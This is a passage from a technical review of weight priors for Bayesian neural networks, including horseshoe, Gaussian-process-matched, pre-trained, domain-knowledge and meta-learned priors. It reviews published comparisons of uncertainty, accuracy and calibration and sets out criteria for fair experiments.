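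A method's robustness to corrupted images can be a poor guide to how well it detects unfamiliar ones. On CIFAR-10, the HMC posterior average did worst on corrupted images but detected house numbers better than a deep ensemble, with an AUC of 0.881 against 0.853. A specialised method based on distances between the network's internal features did far better than both, at 0.991. ShiftMatch changed robustness a great deal and detection much less. In Wang and Aitchison's tests, it moved the AUC for HMC from 0.851 to 0.848 with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data and from 0.874 to 0.920 with the house numbers.

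Training a model to be uncertain can reduce its accuracy. Li and colleagues trained a network to give equal probabilities to all classes on a set of unrelated images. Detection of unfamiliar inputs improved on most benchmarks, but accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10 points. High uncertainty on a blurred photograph is therefore useful to someone who wants a warning, but not to someone who needs the image classified.

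One response is to replace the fixed prior over the weights with one that depends on the input being predicted. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, condition the prior on both the training inputs and the new input, so that uncertainty rises for inputs far from the training data. They report substantially better uncertainty estimates under shift, on synthetic and real data. *Input Adaptive Bayesian Model Averaging* (2025) uses the same idea to set the weight of each of several models at a given input.

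## Priors designed to improve uncertainty

Most of the priors compared so far treat the weights as independent and centred on zero. They differ only in shape and width, and contain almost no information about the task. Researchers have tried to add such information in several ways. Some priors link the weights of a hidden unit so that the data can switch off the whole unit. Others favour functions of a chosen smoothness, or carry over what networks have learned from other data.

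### Gaussian mixtures and the horseshoe

As the Bayesian lasso's sampler exploits, the Laplace prior is a mixture of Gaussians, with a separate exponentially distributed variance v for each weight:

exp(−|w|/b) / 2b = ∫ N(w; 0, v) × exp(−v/2b²) / 2b² dv,

where N(w; 0, v) is the Gaussian density with mean zero and variance v, and the integral runs over all positive v.

If v were known, the posterior mean after an observation z with noise variance 1 would be z × v/(1 + v). The distribution of v therefore determines how strongly the prior shrinks each weight. The posterior mean retains more than 90% of z only if v is above 9, which has a probability of about 1 in 8,000 under a Laplace prior of variance 1.

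The horseshoe prior makes both very weak and very strong shrinkage likely. It sets each weight's standard deviation to √v = τg, where g is a scale shared by many weights and τ is drawn separately for each weight from a half-Cauchy distribution, the positive half of a Cauchy. With g = 1, the chances that a weight keeps more than 90% of an observation or less than 10% of it are 20% each. The density of this share is high at both ends and low in the middle, like a horseshoe.

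This helps when most weights should be close to zero and a few should be large. The table compares three priors, each scaled to shrink an observation of 0.3 to 0.018.

| Prior | Scale | Posterior mean, z = 0.3 | Posterior mean, z = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | s = 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.59 |
| Laplace | b = 0.185 | 0.018 | 4.6 |
| Horseshoe | g = 0.1 | 0.018 | 9.8 |

*Model Selection in Bayesian Neural Networks via Horseshoe Priors* (Ghosh and Doshi-Velez, 2017) applies the idea to whole hidden units. All the weights into a unit share one τ, and all the units in a layer share one g. When a unit's τ is close to zero, so are all its incoming weights, and its output no longer depends on the input. Ghosh and Doshi-Velez wanted the data to determine how many units a network uses, because in an oversized network the posterior over the weights stays wide and the predictions vary too much.

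One experiment compared a horseshoe prior with a Gaussian baseline on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, using networks with one hidden layer of 50, 100 or 1,000 units. The Gaussian prior's scale had its own half-Cauchy prior, so the data could adjust it. As the networks grew, those with the Gaussian prior quickly began to underfit, while those with the horseshoe prior got only slightly worse.

The cause may have been the variational approximation rather than the Gaussian prior. Ghosh and Doshi-Velez used a fully factorised approximation, which Odgers and colleagues found can revert towards the prior as the number of weights grows. The horseshoe may have helped mainly by removing weights that the approximation handled badly. Running a sampler under both priors would distinguish between the two explanations.

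The approximation can also destroy the horseshoe's sparsity, because it is factorised and so ignores the strong correlation between a weight and its scale in the posterior. Ghosh and Doshi-Velez therefore write each weight as w = τgβ, where β has a standard Gaussian prior that is independent of the scales. In a test on labels generated by a network with two hidden units, networks with 15 predicted well under either prior, but only the horseshoe switched units off, so pruning can succeed without improving predictions.

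Mouallem Rosa, Arbel and Nguyen (2026), in *Empowering Bayes with sources of uncertainty*, note that priors with shared and individual scales still leave a lot of posterior probability on small nonzero weights. Their method multiplies the divergence between posterior and prior by a separate factor γ for each group of parameters. Setting every γ to 1 gives the ordinary posterior. A γ close to zero for the individual scales concentrates their posterior almost to a point, so the method nearly optimises those scales while still averaging over the weights. Redundant units then disappear. This resembles choosing each scale by maximising the evidence and can make the error bars too narrow for the same reason.

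### Matching a Gaussian process

*All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* builds the weight prior from the modeller's beliefs about how smooth the function should be. A standard Gaussian prior fits most such beliefs poorly. As tanh networks grow from two to eight layers, the functions drawn from this prior tend to become horizontal lines.

The paper proposes choosing a Gaussian process with suitable functions and fitting the weight prior to it. The process can use the RBF kernel, with one setting for the height of the functions and another for how quickly they vary. Both settings have log-normal priors, so the modeller needs only a rough idea of their values. An algorithm draws functions from the Gaussian process and from the network, then adjusts the parameters of the weight prior to reduce the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of draws. This distance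 measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The algorithm needs only samples from each distribution and no training labels. Stochastic-gradient sampling then draws from the posterior.

The best possible match depends on the network. Suppose the model is f(x) = wx, the prior on w is a zero-mean Gaussian with standard deviation s, and the target process has standard deviation 1 at every input. At x = 1 and x = 2, the model's standard deviations are s and 2s. Matching the two inputs separately, with the squared Wasserstein distance, means minimising (s − 1)² + (2s − 1)². The best value is s = 0.6, which gives standard deviations of 0.6 and 1.2, and no value of s makes both equal to 1. The paper reports good matches for a wide range of networks with smooth nonlinear functions.

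The paper reports that these priors give large and systematic improvements over other weight priors and approximate Bayesian methods, on regression and classification problems and with convolutional networks. It also calls the choice of a Gaussian process "essentially heuristic", because no theory shows that such a prior is better.

Rochussen and Fortuin object that this turns Bayesian deep learning into approximate inference for a Gaussian process. A perfect match would give exactly the Gaussian process's predictions, so any advantage in learning features would have to come from the remaining mismatch. A Gaussian process with a fixed covariance function has a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, whereas a network can learn from the labels which features matter. The objection is weaker for problems with a few meaningful inputs, where a smooth function may describe the truth well. The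 network may then be a practical way to approximate a Gaussian process on a large dataset.

### Priors from pre-trained networks

Many networks are fine-tuned, meaning that they start from weights learned on a large dataset and are then trained on a new task. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) argue in *Pre-Train Your Loss* that starting weights carry over little information, since a good optimiser should reach much the same solution from any starting point. They propose using the earlier training as a prior.

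Let D_S be the source data and D_T the data for the new task. If both came from the same distribution, Bayes' rule would give

p(w | D_S, D_T) ∝ p(D_T | w) p(w | D_S),

so the posterior from the source task would be the right prior for the new one. To approximate it, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues continue the pre-training for a while and save the weights at intervals. The average of the saved weights gives a mean μ, and their variation gives a covariance matrix Σ, which consists of a diagonal part and a few dominant directions. The prior for the new task is a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance cΣ. The new output layer keeps an ordinary zero-mean Gaussian.

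The factor c multiplies the variance from pre-training to allow for differences between the tasks. Suppose pre-training gives a weight a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.01, and the new task gives one observation of the weight, equal to 3, with noise variance 1. The estimate is 2.01 with c = 1, 2.5 with c = 100 and 2.99 with c = 10,000. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues choose c on held-out data.

They pre-trained a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet without using its labels and then trained it on CIFAR-10. The table shows the test error for different numbers of CIFAR-10 images.

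| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.0% | 36.8% | 4.4% |
| Ensemble of fine-tuned networks | 57.0% | 32.3% | 4.6% |
| MAP estimate, pre-trained prior | 49.3% | 26.8% | 4.2% |
| Posterior average, zero-mean prior | 68.0% | 44.9% | 4.4% |
| Posterior average, pre-trained prior | 43.1% | 21.6% | 4.0% |

Posterior averaging with the pre-trained prior also gave the best calibration among the methods compared. After training on 1,000 images, its error was 43% on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test photographs of the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, compared with 52% for ordinary fine-tuning.

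Two features of the comparison favour the pre-trained prior. First, the ensemble members all started from the same pre-trained weights and tended to stay close together, so their predictions were similar and the ensemble was weaker than usual. Second, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tuned the sampler's temperature over values from 1 down to 10^−8 but did not apply a temperature correction to the ordinary network. Because of this tuning, the calibration results may not describe the posterior at T = 1.

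Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2024), in *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors*, repeated the MAP part of the study and found that ordinary fine-tuning works far better than the table suggests. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, its error was 19.1% instead of about 36%, which is lower than the original study's 21.6% for posterior averaging with the pre-trained prior. With 100 images the two methods had about the same error, and with ten images ordinary fine-tuning was worse, at 78.0% against 73.8%.

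Harvey and colleagues tuned every method separately for each dataset and training-set size, and their best guess is that this explains the difference. They also corrected two faults in the released code, which multiplied part of the covariance by c² instead of c and applied weight decay on top of the pre-trained prior.

The table compares the test error and NLL of ordinary fine-tuning with those of two pre-trained priors. The simpler prior, which goes back to Chelba and Acero (2006), uses the mean μ and gives every weight the same variance. The other also uses the covariance Σ.

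| Dataset and number of training images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Prior with mean μ | Prior with μ and Σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 19.1%, 0.71 | 18.1%, 0.68 | 16.5%, 0.58 |
| Flowers, 1,020 | 12.1%, 0.59 | 11.4%, 0.58 | 11.6%, 0.54 |
| Pets, 370 | 45.2%, 1.78 | 44.5%, 1.79 | 42.6%, 1.69 |
| Aircraft types, 1,000 | 59.4%, 2.46 | 48.7%, 2.01 | 49.1%, 2.00 |

The pre-trained priors were much better on aircraft images, made little difference on a set of skin images, and were slightly better on the other datasets. With one image per class, they often did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, although hyperparameter tuning was unreliable in that setting because any class with an image in the validation set had none left for training.

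The covariance Σ helps less than the original study suggested. It clearly improved results on CIFAR-10 and Pets, but the simpler prior did as well on aircraft. The comparison also favoured Σ, since the search for its settings covered 240 combinations, against 24 for each of the other two methods. Harvey and colleagues also examined the proposed explanation, that a pre-trained prior brings the minima of the training and test losses closer together. Across three samples of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the prior brought them closer in one, made little difference in another and moved them further apart in the third.

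Harvey and colleagues studied only MAP estimates, so these results do not test posterior averaging under equal tuning. On CIFAR-10, NLL fell from 0.71 to 0.58, more than one might expect from a 2.6-point gain in accuracy, so the prior with Σ may also have made the network's confidence more accurate. Temperature scaling might have done the same for the ordinary network, but neither study tried it.

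### Knowledge stated as a loss

A prior can include rules that the modeller knows the network's answers should obey. *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors* (Sam, Pukdee and colleagues, 2024) builds priors from any knowledge that can be written as a loss function, such as physical laws, fairness requirements or medical facts.

For example, a doctor may know that a predicted risk should never fall as blood pressure rises. A loss ℓ(w) can measure how badly a network with weights w breaks this rule. Computing it takes patient records but no labels. A prior that favours networks obeying the rule could have a density proportional to

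exp(−Σ w_j²/2s²) × exp(−βℓ(w)),

where β expresses how firmly the modeller believes the rule. Sampling from such a density directly is difficult, so Sam and colleagues use variational inference to obtain a prior that is convenient to work with. They report better predictions than with independent Gaussian priors or Gaussian process priors, and they can transfer the learned priors between network architectures.

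Adding βℓ(w) to the training loss lets an ordinary network use the same rule. If a prior that encodes the rule beats a standard prior that lacks it, this shows that the rule is useful, but not that it works better as a prior than as a penalty. A false rule could also do the most harm far from the training data, where there are no labels to counteract it and the posterior draws would give the same wrong answer.

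### Priors learned from many datasets

Rochussen and Fortuin (2026) learn the prior from a collection of related datasets, which is called meta-learning. For example, suppose each dataset comes from a line y = wx plus noise of variance 1, and the slopes across datasets have mean 3 and variance 0.25. A new dataset contains one observation, y = 2 at x = 1. Under a standard Gaussian prior, the posterior mean of w is 1 and the predictive variance at x = 3 is 5.5. Under a Gaussian prior with the mean and variance of the earlier slopes, the posterior mean is 2.8 and the predictive variance is 2.8. If the new slope resembles the earlier ones, the second prediction is more accurate and its lower variance is justified. If the new slope is −3, the second prediction is wrong and its variance is too low.

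In a network, the prior for the weights into each unit is a Gaussian with its own mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ. Learning these requires a fast way to compute a posterior for each of many thousands of datasets, and Rochussen and Fortuin do this one layer at a time. A small auxiliary network takes each training example and proposes a target value for every hidden unit, along with a noise level that determines how much the target counts. The weights into a unit then have an exact posterior, as in linear regression:

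S = (Σ⁻¹ + HᵀΛH)⁻¹ and m = S(Σ⁻¹μ + HᵀΛt).

Here H contains the layer's inputs for all training examples, t contains the proposed targets, and Λ is a diagonal matrix of inverse noise variances. The method draws the layer's weights from this Gaussian, computes the next layer's inputs, and repeats the calculation there. The last layer uses the real targets.

To train the priors and the auxiliary networks together, the method splits each dataset at random into a context part C and a target part T, and maximises the average of

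log q(y_T | x_T, C) + ELBO(C).

The first term rewards good predictions for T after learning from C. The second, the variational lower bound on the log-evidence of C, favours accurate posterior approximations and priors that make the datasets probable. The resulting prior does not depend on the labels of a new dataset, so it is a weight prior in the sense used here.

Rochussen and Fortuin first checked the approximation on data generated from a known prior, using 10 million draws to estimate the true evidence. Their layer-by-layer posterior was close to the exact one. Mean-field inference and a single Gaussian with correlations between all the weights were both much further from it.

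They then trained priors on collections of functions, including sawtooth waves, step functions and simulated heartbeats. New functions drawn from the learned priors looked almost the same as the originals. For handwritten digits, they treated each image as a dataset that maps pixel positions to brightness. Many draws from the prior were recognisable digits.

These learned priors are all Gaussian, like the standard prior, but they differ from it in their means, their unequal variances and the correlations between weights. The Gaussian shape is therefore not what makes the standard prior so uninformative.

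The main experiment compared learned and standard priors under six inference methods, from a simple Gaussian fit to HMC. The standard prior was a zero-mean Gaussian with variance proportional to 1/width. Three of the four test problems used artificial functions. The fourth involved filling in rainfall maps for an area of central Europe from location and temperature. The dataset contained about 7,300 maps, two for each day of ten years, with 3,500 grid points each. Rochussen and Fortuin kept 16 maps for testing and removed all training points inside Switzerland from those maps, so that predictions there would depend heavily on the prior.

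The learned prior almost always improved both the log predictive density and the average error. On the rainfall problem, draws from the standard prior included negative rainfall, while draws from the learned prior included almost none and reproduced the large dry areas of real maps. But performance under the learned prior still differed considerably between inference methods, so a good prior did not make up for poor inference.

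The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. The standard prior used one fixed scale, and choosing a scale for each problem might remove part of the gain. The comparison also did not include a deep ensemble. The Swiss test is easier than it looks because the maps used to learn the prior included Switzerland. The network had no rainfall readings from there on the test day, but its prior already contained information about the region. The experiment therefore shows how well the prior fills gaps in a region it was trained on, but not how well it works on a new kind of map.

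The method also needs many related datasets, because a prior learned from only a few can overfit. In one test, Rochussen and Fortuin learned a prior for predicting the age of abalone, a shellfish, from one dataset of males and one of females, and tested it on infants. The prior overfitted when all its parameters were learned, and it performed best when 80% were learned and the rest were left at their standard values. In a similar test with ten groups of mouse cells, the best share was 50%. Each figure comes from comparing several shares on a single test dataset, so it is weak evidence of what would work elsewhere.

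Rochussen and Fortuin acknowledge that the problem of finding a good prior for a single dataset is unsolved. Computation is another limit because it grows steeply with network width. The networks in the rainfall experiment had three hidden layers of 64 units, and learning their prior took about 22 hours on a powerful graphics processor.

### Is careful design worth the effort?

Sceptics of prior design can point to the HMC experiments, in which posterior averaging with an ordinary Gaussian prior beat deep ensembles on familiar test data over a wide range of prior scales. Cheng and colleagues found that changing the prior family mattered less than changing the inference method or the temperature. On this view, someone with limited time would do better to improve the inference. Deep ensembles and temperature scaling need no prior design, whereas sampling with a pre-trained prior takes about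 five times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning and ten times as much for each prediction. Harvey and colleagues also found that most of a large reported gain vanished once the baseline was properly tuned.

The opposing case is that researchers have tested simple families of priors far more often than informative ones. Swapping a Gaussian for a Laplace or Student-t distribution leaves the weights independent and centred on zero, so finding little difference between these families does not show that means and correlations are unimportant. Fortuin also argues from the no-free-lunch theorem that, because no learning algorithm is best on every problem, no prior is either, and each task may have its own best prior. This argument shows that better priors can exist, but not that anyone can find them with reasonable effort.

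The prior matters less as data accumulate, as both sides expect. On aircraft, the simpler pre-trained prior was 10.7 points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning with 1,000 images, but only 0.2 points more accurate with 5,000. Those who think standard priors are good enough expect more accurate inference to shrink the gap between standard and designed priors, while those who think the missing information matters expect the gap to remain even under HMC. Rochussen and Fortuin's results favour the second prediction for problems where many related datasets are available.

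The two sides also disagree about whether a designed prior still helps after corrections that take little compute, such as temperature scaling. Temperature scaling should do as well as a prior that only makes a network less overconfident. But it cannot identify the inputs on which the network is likely to be wrong, so a prior that does this should keep an advantage, which should be largest where training data are missing. The earlier results for EmpCov support both sides, since the prior made posterior averaging more robust to noise but only enough to match deep ensembles.

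### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test must tune the scale of each prior equally well. Otherwise an effect of the prior's width can be mistaken for an effect of its design, as may have happened in the galaxy study. The test must also use the same inference method for every prior, preferably an accurate one, since mean-field inference can make a standard prior look worse than it is. The baselines should include a tuned ordinary network with temperature scaling and a deep ensemble with varied members. Every method needs the same total amount of computation, including that used to learn the prior and search for settings. The results should report accuracy, calibration and out-of-distribution detection separately, since methods often rank differently on each.

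The table applies these requirements to the three studies with the most detailed comparisons.

| Requirement | Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues | Harvey and colleagues | Rochussen and Fortuin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tuning | Doubtful: others got far better results from the baseline | Yes, with a larger search for the prior with Σ | No: the standard prior had a fixed scale |
| Same inference | Yes | Yes, MAP only | Yes, for each of six methods |
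| Strong baselines | An ensemble with very similar members | Tuned fine-tuning, but no ensemble | No deep ensemble |
| Equal compute | Yes for the ensemble, apart from learning the prior | Same number of training steps, but unequal searches | No: learning the prior is extra |
| Separate measures | Accuracy, NLL and calibration, but no detection | Accuracy or AUC, and NLL | Average error and log predictive density |

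None of the three meets every requirement. Harvey and colleagues come closest on tuning, but they leave out posterior averaging, where a prior should affect uncertainty most. Their network had about 23 million weights, and the gains may differ in much larger models or when the source task is closer to the new one. The most useful next experiment would add posterior averaging to their tuning procedure and compare it with ensembles of separately pre-trained networks.
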